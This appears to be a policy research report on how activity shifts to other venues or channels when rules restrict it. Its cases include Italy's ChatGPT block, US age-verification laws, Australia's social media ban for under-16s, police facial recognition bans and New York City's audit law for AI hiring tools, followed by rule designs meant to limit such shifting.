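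Bonabi and colleagues also tested whether programmers had switched to GitHub Copilot, a paid AI coding tool that the block didn't affect. If they had, output should have fallen less in programming languages that Copilot fully supported. It fell by 5.2 percent in those languages and 8.5 percent in the others. The researchers treat these figures as similar and conclude that there was no substantial switch. The gap suggests some switching, but it could be due to chance, and a separate measure, how often programmers took up new languages, suggests the opposite.

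The two teams disagree about whether users could switch to another general chatbot. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues date Bard's European launch to July 2023 and Claude's to May 2024. The second account is more specific and seems more reliable. If it is right, the block shows what people do when they have few alternatives. Neither team measured use of other chatbots directly.

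ChatGPT was also only about four months old when the block began, so few companies could have built their work around it. Users today have many rival chatbots and can run open-weight models on their own computers. A similar block would probably cause more switching now, but the Italian evidence can't show how much more.

### Searches after US age-verification laws

Since 2023, about half of US states have required pornography websites to verify that visitors are adults. These laws are a better test of switching because users had close substitutes. Pornhub, the largest site, added age checks in Louisiana and blocked all users in most of the other states. XVideos, a large rival based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws and stayed open, expecting that states would struggle to enforce them against a foreign company.

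Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google search data to study how people responded to age-verification laws. After a first look at Louisiana, they registered their predictions and method before running the main analysis, which made it harder to select only favorable results. For states that adopted a law, they used data from states without one to estimate what searches would have been otherwise (a "synthetic control"), then compared that estimate with actual searches.

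Over three months, searches for Pornhub fell by 51 percent, while those for XVideos rose by 48.1 percent and those for VPNs by 23.6 percent. The results held up under many other reasonable choices of method. The Phoenix Center, a think tank that repeated part of the analysis, argues that the availability of VPNs makes the laws' effectiveness questionable.

Google reports searches for each term relative to that term's own peak, so the 51 percent fall for Pornhub and the 48 percent rise for XVideos have different bases, and dividing 48 by 51 doesn't give the share of lost activity that moved. If Pornhub started with 1,000 searches and XVideos with 500, Pornhub would lose 510 and XVideos would gain about 240, a leakage rate of 47 percent. If both started with 1,000, the rate would be 94 percent.

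Searches are also an imperfect measure of visits. Someone may search for XVideos once, save the address and return every day without searching again. If a Texan connects through a VPN server in New York, Google places them in New York, so Texas appears to lose a user who never stopped. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, Lang and colleagues show that national searches for each site correlate with estimates of its traffic at above 0.8. This supports using searches to follow a site's popularity in normal times, but it is weaker support after a law changes how people reach the site.

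### Where the browsing time went

The economists Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) have since measured visits directly in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, using records from about 550,000 US adults who had agreed to let a research company track their browsing. The company knew which part of the country each device was registered in, so a VPN couldn't hide its location. Brown and colleagues compared devices in states where Pornhub had shut down with devices in states where it was still open, from 16 weeks before each shutdown to eight weeks after.

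Before the shutdowns, the average device spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 most popular adult sites. The table shows what happened to that time in the second month after a shutdown.

| What happened to the time | Minutes per week | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Was already on sites that never complied | 2.29 | 50% |
| Stayed on complying sites, probably through VPNs | 1.41 | 30% |
| Moved from complying to non-complying sites | 0.49 | 10% |
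| Stopped | 0.49 | 10% |

Complying sites lost 0.98 minutes and non-complying sites gained 0.49, a leakage rate of 50 percent. But that calculation counts VPN use as still under the law's control. If VPN use counts as escape, about 80 percent of the time once spent on complying sites either moved to non-complying sites or got around the block. Measuring only switching between sites would miss most of the escape.

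Although the two studies cover somewhat different states and periods, these figures also show that a surge in searches can overstate a change in use. Nearly all the time that moved went to XVideos and a sister site. Their combined use rose by at most 28 percent, while searches for XVideos rose by 48 percent.

Brown and colleagues inferred the VPN figure because they couldn't see whether a device was using a VPN. They counted almost any time still spent on a blocked site as VPN use. Some people may only have looked at the page announcing the block. If that were common, the figure should have shrunk as people learned about the law, but it didn't. The data also leave out private browsing windows and include few phones, although most visits to Pornhub come from phones.

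Most users who switched chose the nearest substitute, a large, familiar competitor that had ignored the law. No noticeable number moved to obscure sites, though legislators often worry that a rule will drive users to the least responsible providers.

The study has no data on minors, whom the laws were meant to protect. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their use less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more, which suggests that teenagers might do the same. But use fell more on computers in households with children than in those without. Brown and colleagues consider the evidence on minors inconclusive.

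The laws could have reduced harm even though much of the use continued through VPNs or on other sites. About as many hours stopped as moved to another site. Leaving aside any harm from VPN use, total harm would rise only if an hour on the new site did more than twice as much harm as an hour on the old one. But VPN use may matter, because three times as many hours continued through VPNs as moved to other sites, and Phoenix Center points out that some free VPNs carry privacy and security risks.

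### Australia's age limit for social media

In December 2025 Australia barred under-16s from holding accounts on ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. A platform that fails to take reasonable steps to keep them out can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but teenagers and their parents face no penalty.

*Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 507 Australians aged 14 to 18, taken about four months after the ban began. Among those aged 14 and 15, 63.8 percent had used a banned platform in the past week, compared with 87.1 percent of the older group, whom the ban didn't cover. If the younger group would otherwise have used the platforms at the same rate as the older one, the ban had stopped about 27 percent of those who would have used them (1 − 63.8 ÷ 87.1). Using Americans aged 14 and 15 as the comparison group raises the estimate to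 35 percent.

Even that effect seems to have been temporary. A revised version of the paper, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (2026), puts adherence among 14- and 15-year-olds at about 25 percent after four months and about 5 percent two months later. On average, teenagers said they would stop using social media if about two thirds of their peers did. Few had stopped, and teenagers saw those who had as less popular. Two of the researchers disclose a financial interest in a company that makes tools for healthier technology use.

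University of Newcastle's *Australia's social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026) reports little change in social media use among 408 adolescents, whom a study followed from before the ban until three months after it began. According to BMJ Group, whose medical journal published the study, daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among those aged 14 and 15, stayed stable among younger children, and rose from 80 to 89 percent among those over 16.

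Use among the 14- and 15-year-olds fell by 9 percentage points. If it would otherwise have risen as much as the older group's did, the ban lowered it by 18 points. But the older group's use may have risen simply because older teenagers were gaining independence. The sample was also small and mostly from one state, and the participants reported their own use.

Most of the teenagers who carried on did not change venue. In a survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, 64 percent of 14- and 15-year-olds said no platform had removed their account. The most common workarounds were lying about their age, giving a false birth date, and using the account of a parent or older sibling. About 30 percent mentioned VPNs, but the question seems to have covered methods they had seen others use as well as their own. That may explain the difference from the findings of the Newcastle researchers, who saw little sign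 of widespread VPN use, according to GMX. In a separate survey, a substantial minority of parents had noticed a move to other platforms.

Many teenagers probably stayed on their existing platforms because a rival is of little use if nobody they know uses it. An AI chatbot works equally well whether or not a user's friends use it, so social media is a poor guide to how people would leave one. If a popular chatbot began to check ages strictly, a teenager could switch to another the same day.

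The UK plans its own ban for under-16s and intends to require "highly effective age assurance" rather than the reasonable steps Australia requires. That could stop many children from using false birth dates, but it would also make platforms outside the rule more attractive. Better evidence should come from the Australian government's evaluation by Stanford's Social Media Lab. The evaluation involves more than 4,000 children, each with a parent, and will run for two years, according to Education Next's *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*

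### Police and facial recognition

Public agencies can also move an activity by asking someone else to do it. San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and Austin did so in 2020. The Washington Post found that officers in both cities had since asked other agencies to run suspects' photographs through those agencies' systems. The newspaper obtained documents through public records requests and from anonymous sources, according to PetaPixel's *Police Are Getting Around Legally Banned Facial Recognition* (2024).

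San Francisco's police asked other agencies at least five times to run facial recognition searches, and none of these requests produced a match. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do* reports that some requests went to a regional intelligence centre and others to the police in neighbouring Daly City. Austin's police received the results of at least 13 searches from a neighbouring department and appeared to get matches from some.

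The San Francisco department told the Post that the requests broke the city's rules and that it had not authorised them. The officers still violated the ban when they moved the search to another agency, because the ban also covers information that comes from facial recognition. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition Despite Bans* (2021) reports that some departments elsewhere believed they could lawfully keep using the technology.

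New Orleans police relied on a private non-profit, Project NOLA, rather than another department. Its camera network compared the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people and sent alerts to officers. A 2022 city ordinance allowed police to use facial recognition only in limited circumstances, and in 2025 the police chief suspended the alerts while the department reviewed whether they complied with it. A private network can be an accountability haven even if nobody built it for that purpose, because it may not have to keep the records or make the public reports that a city requires of its police.

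These cases are the most direct evidence that an activity involving AI moved after a rule restricted it, but they can't show how much of it moved. There were eighteen documented requests in two large cities over several years. If the departments would otherwise have run thousands of searches, the bans stopped nearly all of them. But the true number of requests may be much higher, since an officer can phone a colleague in the next town without leaving a record. It is also unclear how often officers asked neighbouring departments for searches before the bans.

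### Illinois's limits on AI therapy

In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling. The company behind Ash, a chatbot designed for therapy, responded by withdrawing it from the state, though its users could still seek help elsewhere.

A general chatbot is the obvious alternative to Ash. The law applies to services offered as therapy, so a company that sells a general assistant may fall outside it even if people regularly tell the assistant about their depression. A user who moved from Ash to such an assistant would have changed venue because of the rule, possibly to a product with fewer safeguards for people in crisis. Users might instead have found a human therapist or stopped looking for help.

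No known data show which of these happened. Growth in emotional conversations with ChatGPT in Illinois would not be enough to tell, because such use has also grown in many places without a similar law. AI companies could compare the growth in Illinois with that in neighbouring states, ideally among people who had used Ash before it withdrew. Identifying those people would require linking Ash's customer records to another company's records of very private conversations, which may be hard to justify.

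### How much stopped, how much moved and for how long

| Restriction | Use that stopped | Use that moved or got around the rule | Did the response last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's ChatGPT block | Unknown | More interest in VPNs, no clear switch to Copilot | VPN searches faded within days, and the block ended after four weeks |
| US age-verification laws | About 10% of browsing time | About 10% to other sites, about 30% probably through VPNs | Yes, for at least eight weeks |
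| Australia's social media ban | About a quarter of 14- and 15-year-olds had stopped after four months | Mostly continued use of the same platforms | Adherence fell to about 5% after six months |
| Police facial recognition bans | Unknown | At least 18 requests to other agencies in two cities | Requests continued after the bans, but nobody has a reliable count |
| Illinois's AI therapy law | One product withdrew | Unknown | Unknown |

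The US browsing study deserves the most weight because it measured behaviour instead of searches or survey answers, and could distinguish people who stopped from people who used VPNs. It estimated that only a tenth of the browsing time stopped, but that figure shouldn't be applied to AI because half the market had ignored the law from the start. A rule that every major AI provider followed would leave users fewer easy substitutes.

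Early results can overstate how much people evade a ban or how well it works. In Italy, interest in VPNs surged in the first two days but soon faded. After four months, Australia's ban appeared to work for a quarter of the teenagers it covered, but most of that effect had disappeared by the sixth month. A study of venue shifting after an AI rule therefore needs to run for at least several months, and preferably longer if the rule depends on people's habits.

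Organisations may respond differently from the individuals in most of these studies. A person can install a VPN in minutes and risk almost nothing, but a company that does the same is bound by contracts and has auditors and employees who might report it. The police cases show that organisational rules don't stop every workaround. In both cities, though, officers got around the ban through colleagues they already worked with, and the requests became known only because some of them left written records.

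## What audits and surveys show about AI use that goes unreported

New York City's Local Law 144 was supposed to create a public record of AI in hiring by making employers publish audits of their software. Employers have published few, but that alone doesn't show whether they stopped using the software, moved it to channels the law doesn't cover, or broke the law.

### What employers have to publish

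The yearly audit compares how a tool treats people of different sexes and races. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio". In an example from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), software selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7 percent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6 percent), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

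US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it doesn't bar employers from using a tool with a much lower ratio. In another of the city's examples, a "culture fit" score gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33.

Employers must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that they will use such a tool. The notice has to explain how to ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one.

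These duties apply only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion, which depends on how much the employer relies on its output. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) gives an example in which recruiters choose ten people to interview and software then removes those who aren't a "good fit". The law covers this use because the software's output overrides the recruiters' choices.

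An employer can avoid the audit by giving a score less weight or by using software that falls outside the law's technical definition. The definition covers only tools in which a computer at least partly determines which facts about a candidate matter or how much they count. An employer that switched to software that awards five points for a degree and three for each year of experience, with people setting all the points, would no longer need an audit.

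The law covers a fully remote job if its associated office is in New York City. For employers with offices both inside and outside the city, the department says only that coverage requires a "fact specific analysis". Such an employer might try to avoid coverage by assigning its remote jobs to a New Jersey office, while screening the same applicants with the same tool. No employer is known to have done this because of the law.

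### What the student investigators found

*Null Compliance* tested whether a determined job seeker could find the audits and notices. In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, student investigators spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites. Most of the employers had hired Cornell University graduates, so the results may not apply to warehouse or restaurant jobs.

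| Employers | Number searched | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers posted both an audit summary and a notice. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent to applicants by email or post. Employers have to make audit summaries available through their websites, but the summaries can be hard to find there. Consumer Reports emailed the employers to check the results and learned from the 26 replies that the search had missed two audits.

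### Why a missing audit proves so little

If only covered employers post audits, the share of employers with a posted audit depends on two unknown numbers:

share with a posted audit = share using a covered tool × share of those users that post.

In the student study, 18 of 391 employers, or 4.6 percent, had posted the required document. The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 used a covered tool. It would be 90 percent if 20 did and 6 percent if 300 did. The "null compliance" in the study's title means that outsiders can't tell whether a missing document is a violation, because they don't know whether the law applied.

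Each of the following histories would leave an applicant with no audit to find:

| What the employer did | What it amounts to | Records that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Never used a scoring tool | No use | Software purchases |
| Stopped using one | Exit | Cancelled contracts and usage logs |
| Gave the score less weight | Reclassification | Instructions to recruiters before and after the law |
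| Switched to a tool with criteria set by people | Reclassification | The old and new tools' designs |
| Moved the scoring from applicants to a résumé bank | Venue shifting | Usage logs for each stage of hiring |
| Kept using a covered tool and posted nothing | Violation | Usage logs and evidence of the score's weight |

A posted audit doesn't necessarily mean that a tool is covered, either. One employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered. Some employers may publish audits they don't need, out of caution or to improve their reputation, so the 18 audits don't give a firm minimum for the number of covered tools.

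The employer survey did little to narrow the possibilities because most of the firms that replied said the law didn't apply to them. It would have revealed more if it had asked each firm what it used before the law and what it changed afterwards.

### Signs that employers withhold bad results

An employer whose audit shows poor results may risk less by illegally withholding them than by publishing them. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and the published audit could help the people suing.

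In the audits that employers published, only nine of the 386 impact ratios reported in *Null Compliance* were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. In interviews for a companion study, however, people in the audit industry said that many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule. Several audit firms also said that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post them. This is the most direct evidence of concealment in New York, though it relies on auditors' recollections and doesn't show how common the practice is.

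Before the students began their search in October 2023, one employer had removed an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. It didn't answer the researchers' questions. The city requires employers to keep a summary online for six months after they last use the tool, so the removal was a violation if the employer had used the tool for a New York job since enforcement began in July. If it had stopped before then, the removal may have been lawful.

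Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues made a much larger collection for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). Six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports, which contained 116 audits published by early November 2024. The city keeps no central archive, and some employers and auditors replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. Without saved copies, nobody could check whether a tool had become fairer or an employer had stopped reporting on it.

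The researchers found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report estimated that more than 98 percent use applicant-tracking software. Such software often uses automation or AI, but a company may use it only to store applications and schedule interviews, so the gap between these figures is not a violation rate.

Published ratios can also look better than they should because applicants don't always state their sex or race. In an invented example, a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women who stated their sex, which gives women a ratio of 0.84. Among applicants who didn't state their sex, it selects 10 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women. In total, it selects 60 of 120 men and 46 of 120 women, so the true ratio is 0.77. Gerchick and colleagues show that missing data could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule in the real audits.

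### What the city missed

The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting.

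One company could account for several of the 17 potential violations, so the count doesn't show how many of the 32 companies broke the law. The companies were also an unusual group. The city chose them because publications from Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified their audits. The Comptroller's finding therefore shows that the city missed problems in documents anyone could read, but it doesn't measure violations among employers that posted nothing.

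The city relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and Hoodline (2026) reports that it received only two in the period. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent never reached the right department, according to DLA Piper. One caller was told to take the complaint to the accused employer. If real callers had the same failure rate, two complaints would represent only about eight attempts, so bad routing alone doesn't explain the low number.

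Applicants may not know they have anything to complain about. The city's guidance asks them to give the tool's name and type, which someone who received no notice is unlikely to know. An employer that hides its tool is therefore less likely to face a complaint than one that posts a flawed notice.

Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the City Council in June 2025 that the department had not received a significant number of complaints, was not expert in AI, and had received no new resources when the law passed (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). In its response to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak evidence of compliance, because the department depended on complaints and rarely looked for violations itself.

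*Null Compliance* argues that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the department can do so but rarely does. The department agreed to 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

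### Enforcement since the audit

The department has since become more assertive under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. This warning concerns future enforcement and does not show that the city has begun to penalise employers under Local Law 144.

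A New York City Council bill introduced in 2026 would create an office to run an online complaint portal and recommend enforcement, according to Hoodline. The Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated hiring tools affect employees. If that study counted how many employers use such tools, it could help supply the number missing from the student study.

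Stronger enforcement could also cause more venue shifting. If the city starts to impose large penalties, employers may find it worthwhile to move the software to résumé banks or assign remote jobs to another office. Researchers would need to record how employers use these tools before that happens, or they will again have no baseline for later figures.

### When employees don't tell their employer

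An employer may honestly say it uses no AI in hiring and be wrong. Suppose a recruiter pastes 60 résumés into a chatbot on a personal phone and interviews the ten people it ranks highest. Software has effectively chosen whom to interview, but the company has no vendor contract, no usage log and no reason to order an audit. An anonymous survey of recruiters might find this use, but a search of company websites could not.

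Survey estimates of unreported AI use would depend heavily on the wording of the question. Asking whether employees have ever used AI without telling their manager would count someone who once used it to correct the grammar in an email, even at a company with no AI policy. To measure the unreported use that matters for accountability, a survey should ask about a recent period, a specific task and whether the employer had banned AI or required disclosure.

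Employees may also hide their AI use when surveyed. Researchers can reduce this problem with a list experiment, in which nobody has to admit directly to breaking the rules. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements and say how many apply to them. The other half see the same four plus "I used AI for work last month against my employer's rules". If the first group's average is 1.8 and the second's is 2.1, the difference suggests that about 30 percent broke the rules. The method needs a large sample and can't identify who broke them.

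A single survey can show that hidden use exists, but not that a workplace restriction caused it. In an invented example, 60 percent of a company's staff use an approved chatbot and another 10 percent secretly use personal accounts. The company then bans chatbots. A year later, 5 percent still use the previously approved one and 40 percent use personal accounts. At a similar company with no ban, approved use stays at 60 percent over the same year, while secret use rises from 10 to 20 percent.

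The ban can therefore account for only 20 points of the 30-point rise in secret use. Approved use fell by 55 points, so the leakage rate is 20 ÷ 55, or about 36 percent. If a survey were taken only after the ban, it would measure secret use at 40 percent, and readers could mistake all of that use for a response to the ban.

Comparing companies with and without bans at a single point in time could mislead as well. A company may ban chatbots because it discovered employees pasting client data into them, in which case the hidden use came before the ban. Companies with bans may also employ more people in jobs where AI is useful.

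Hidden AI use doesn't always involve a change of venue. An employee who switches from a company account to a personal one moves the work to a channel the employer can't monitor, but someone who keeps using the same personal account and stops mentioning it has only made that use harder to observe.

### Telling a hidden tool from one that moved

Usage logs could separate these cases for hiring software. Suppose a firm's software scored 10,000 New York applicants in the year before the audit requirement took effect and none in the year after, while the number of people it scored in the firm's résumé bank rose from zero to 10,000. That would be strong evidence that the firm had shifted its scoring to the résumé bank, especially if similar firms outside New York did not make the same change. If the software still scored 10,000 applicants and the firm posted no audit, the firm had not shifted its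 scoring. It either broke the law or gave the score too little weight for the law to apply, and its instructions to recruiters could help show which.

In a 2023 presentation, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection already advised employers to keep much of this information, including records of every electronic tool used in hiring, how they used it, and what other methods they used to evaluate candidates. But employers don't have to follow this advice, and the department would still have to ask for the records. Unless Levine reverses the decision not to look beyond complaints, an employer that has posted nothing is unlikely to receive such a request.

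## Which rule designs hold when use moves

An employer can avoid New York's audit law by changing how much a score counts, because the law's coverage depends on how the employer uses the score in its own process. Legislators could instead tie duties to what software does to a person, apply rules that follow a product across a border, coordinate with other governments, protect rights in private disputes, send inspectors into companies, or track where use moves and extend the rule to cover it. Each option blocks a different kind of shift, and most have a longer track record outside AI.

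### Rules that depend on the effect on a person

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers software that people use to "materially influence" a decision about someone's job, education, home, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The firm that left New York's law by cutting the weight of its score from 40 to 35 percent would still have duties in Colorado.

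A company also avoids little by building the tool only for its own use. It doesn't have the duties of a developer, which are mostly to give customers documentation, but it still has to tell people about the software, explain an adverse decision within 30 days and, where "commercially reasonable", let a trained person reconsider it.

California's privacy rules leave out systems whose output a person meaningfully reviews, according to ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison. But the state's employment rules, in force since October 2025, cover software that merely facilitates a human decision.

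| Rule | What triggers it | Does careful human review take the tool outside? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | The score stands alone, outweighs everything else or overrules people | Only if the score also loses its dominant role | Audit and notice |
| California privacy rules | Software replaces or largely replaces human judgement | Yes | Notice, explanation and often an opt-out |
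| California employment rules | Software makes or facilitates a decision | No | Obey discrimination law and keep records |
| Colorado | The output is a real factor and affects the outcome | Possibly | Notice, explanation and a chance of human review |

The rules with the broadest triggers add the lightest duties. California's employment rules mainly apply existing discrimination law to software. Colorado's 2024 law would have required risk programmes and yearly impact assessments, but it never took effect, and the new act drops both requirements. An employer therefore has less reason to try to avoid Colorado's new act than New York's law.

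ZwillGen suggests that a company might still fall outside Colorado's act if a person examined every output and its inputs and reached an independent judgement. This review could be a real improvement or a pretence, and Yew and colleagues warn that people tend to over-rely on AI advice. The hours spent on review would help show which it is. If an employer receives 2,000 applications, spending ten minutes on each takes about 333 hours, while spending 30 seconds on each takes about 17.

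Colorado's act also has exclusions that people could use to reclassify a tool:

- Software that only summarises or organises information for a person is outside the act. A vendor could replace a score with a summary that puts the favoured candidates' strengths first.
- "Search" is outside too. An employer that scores its résumé bank could call this a search, although the act protects people who haven't applied for a job, so the argument might fail.
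- General chatbots are outside if nobody intends them for such decisions and their terms forbid it. It is unclear whether a recruiter who ignores the terms and pastes in 60 résumés brings the chatbot back under the act.

A company can classify the same product differently under different rules. Yew and colleagues describe how Chrysler imported its 2001 car as a passenger car to avoid a tax on trucks, then removed the rear seats so that it counted as a truck under environmental rules. An AI vendor could similarly promise customers a tool that finds the best candidates and tell regulators that it only organises files.

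The attorney general can narrow these gaps by rule. According to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), the August draft sets out when human review is meaningful and gives duties to "midstream" developers, those between the original developer and the final user. Byte Back (2026) reports that the draft proposes detailed standards for material influence. The attorney general scheduled a hearing for 26 October (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*), and the act requires final rules on explanations and consumer rights by 1 January.

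The act hasn't taken effect, so nobody can yet measure how employers respond to it. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it further. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, many people in the technology industry had warned that the 2024 law would make companies avoid doing business in Colorado. That prediction came from an industry with an interest in a lighter law, and nobody could test it because the 2024 law never applied.

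### Duties that cross the border with the product

The EU's border carbon charge addresses a similar problem in the steel industry, where production can move offshore. European steelmakers have to pay for their emissions, so since January 2026 the EU has also charged for the emissions from making imported steel, cement, aluminium and a few other goods. The importer in the EU pays the charge, rather than the foreign factory.

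Suppose a foreign steelworks emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide to make a tonne of steel. The European carbon price is €80 per tonne, and the steelworks has already paid €30 per tonne at home. The importer owes the difference, 2 × (€80 − €30), or €100. A European company that moved its steelworks abroad would therefore pay the same total for its emissions on steel it sold in Europe as if it had stayed. The charge will be lower until the EU finishes phasing out the free permits it gives its own factories.

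Companies can get around the charge in at least two ways. A foreign producer with one clean plant and one dirty plant can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which lowers its bill without lowering its emissions. Manufacturers can also use dirty steel in a product that the charge doesn't cover. An AI vendor could similarly give European customers a carefully tested model and everyone else a worse one. That would still protect people in Europe, which is all many AI rules aim to do.

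It is too early to tell whether the charge keeps factories in Europe. Few had left before it began, so even good data may show little change.

Its treatment of missing information may be the most useful part for AI. If an importer can't get reliable figures from the factory, the EU applies a default estimate meant to be unfavourable, which gives the importer a reason to demand the figures or change supplier. Under Colorado's act, by contrast, an employer has to tell a rejected applicant the software's name, developer and sources of data only "to the extent" that the developer has supplied the information, so an employer with an uncooperative foreign vendor can lawfully explain less. Legislators could instead presume that software without documentation had failed its tests unless the employer proves otherwise.

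Unlike imported steel, which customs officers can weigh, a list of 50 names emailed by a contractor in India crosses the border without inspection. Enforcing an AI rule of this kind therefore depends on finding the employer that uses the list.

A duty can also depend on who is affected. Colorado's act protects job applicants who live in the state and people elsewhere whom a company evaluates for an opportunity in Colorado. An employer that does business in Colorado therefore can't avoid the act for Colorado residents by assigning a remote job to its Utah office, though it might avoid New York's law that way.

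A rule that follows a person can harm the people it protects if employers can avoid it by excluding them. When Colorado began requiring salaries in job advertisements in 2021, some national employers advertised remote jobs that were closed to Colorado residents. State officials responded that an employer with staff in Colorado had to publish the salary even if the advertisement excluded Coloradans.

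Foreign governments may object to such reach, and India has criticised the carbon charge as a trade barrier. Companies also face overlapping duties, since Colorado's act covers some data that California's privacy rules exempt (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The EU reduced this burden for carbon by exempting companies that import less than 50 tonnes of most covered goods a year, which exempts most importers but still covers nearly all the emissions. A similar exemption for AI would have to be based on the number of people affected, not on staff or revenue, because a company with five employees can screen a million applicants.

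### Reporting in many countries at once

Automatic exchange of account information makes it harder to escape a tax treaty by moving money to another haven, as some depositors did after 2009. Under the Common Reporting Standard, which over 100 jurisdictions have joined since exchanges began in 2017, banks identify foreign customers and report their balances and income every year. The bank's own government then passes the reports to each customer's home country.

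Deposits in havens fell as the havens adopted the standard, which suggests that it affected more evaders than the earlier treaties did. Some money appears to have gone to the United States, which hasn't joined. American law makes foreign banks report on American customers, but the United States sends back less about foreigners' accounts. Evaders can also move wealth into assets that the standard largely leaves out, such as houses, or leave it in place and claim a false country of residence. These responses make the fall in deposits larger than the fall in evasion.

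Broad agreements also make it more profitable to stay out. Suppose evaders want to move €100 million out of havens that have begun to share information. If ten equally attractive havens remain outside the agreement, each gains €10 million, but a single remaining haven could gain the whole amount. The last government to join therefore gives up the most, and other governments may need to offer it something or threaten penalties, as the G20 did in 2009.

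For AI, regulators in many countries could exchange incident reports and lists of the companies that run the most powerful models. A developer would then gain less secrecy by moving a project from California to Singapore. But the tax system works because banks already know who owns an account and how much is in it. A company that rents out computing power knows who pays and how much they use, but it often doesn't know whether they are screening job applicants or folding proteins.

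Exchange also spreads sensitive information. A list of customers' balances is valuable to criminals, and details of an unreleased model's weaknesses could be even more valuable. Governments could limit this by exchanging only the developer's identity and the incident's type and date, and requiring a specific request for the rest.

### Rights that survive a private resolution

US law on sexual harassment shows how legislators can prevent arbitration clauses from keeping disputes out of court. Since March 2022, a person who alleges sexual harassment or assault has been able to choose court even after signing such a clause. The person can still choose arbitration once the dispute has begun. A judge decides whether the law applies, regardless of the contract's terms.

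A rule like the last one could have spared one of the Texas families who sued Character.AI most of the six months it spent getting back to court. If Congress passed a similar law for children harmed by chatbots, a judge could decide at the start whether a family had to arbitrate. A state probably couldn't do this alone, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides most state limits on arbitration clauses.

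A second federal law, from December 2022, stops companies from enforcing promises of silence about sexual harassment that people made before a dispute arose. The two sides can still agree to silence in a settlement. California goes further and forbids settlements that hide the facts of many such claims, although the claimant can ask to stay anonymous and the amount can remain secret. Under a similar rule for AI, Megan Garcia could have kept the settlement amount private while other parents learned what evidence she had found about the chatbot.

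But California's limit applies only once someone has filed a claim in court or with a public agency. A company that wants silence has a reason to settle before then, when fewer people know about the dispute. An AI rule could avoid this incentive by also covering settlements reached before filing. Without secrecy, though, some companies would pay less or refuse to settle, and a family that needed money for treatment would have to wait.

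The effects of the harassment laws are hard to measure. The MeToo movement had already led more people to report harassment and some large companies to abandon forced arbitration, so a rise in lawsuits after 2022 would not show what the federal laws contributed. A harassment claim is also easier to recognise than an AI claim. If every dispute involving software could go to court, a worker could escape arbitration over unpaid wages by pointing out that a program calculated the pay. A narrower exception, for physical injury to a child or for a decision that software materially influenced, would be easier to apply.

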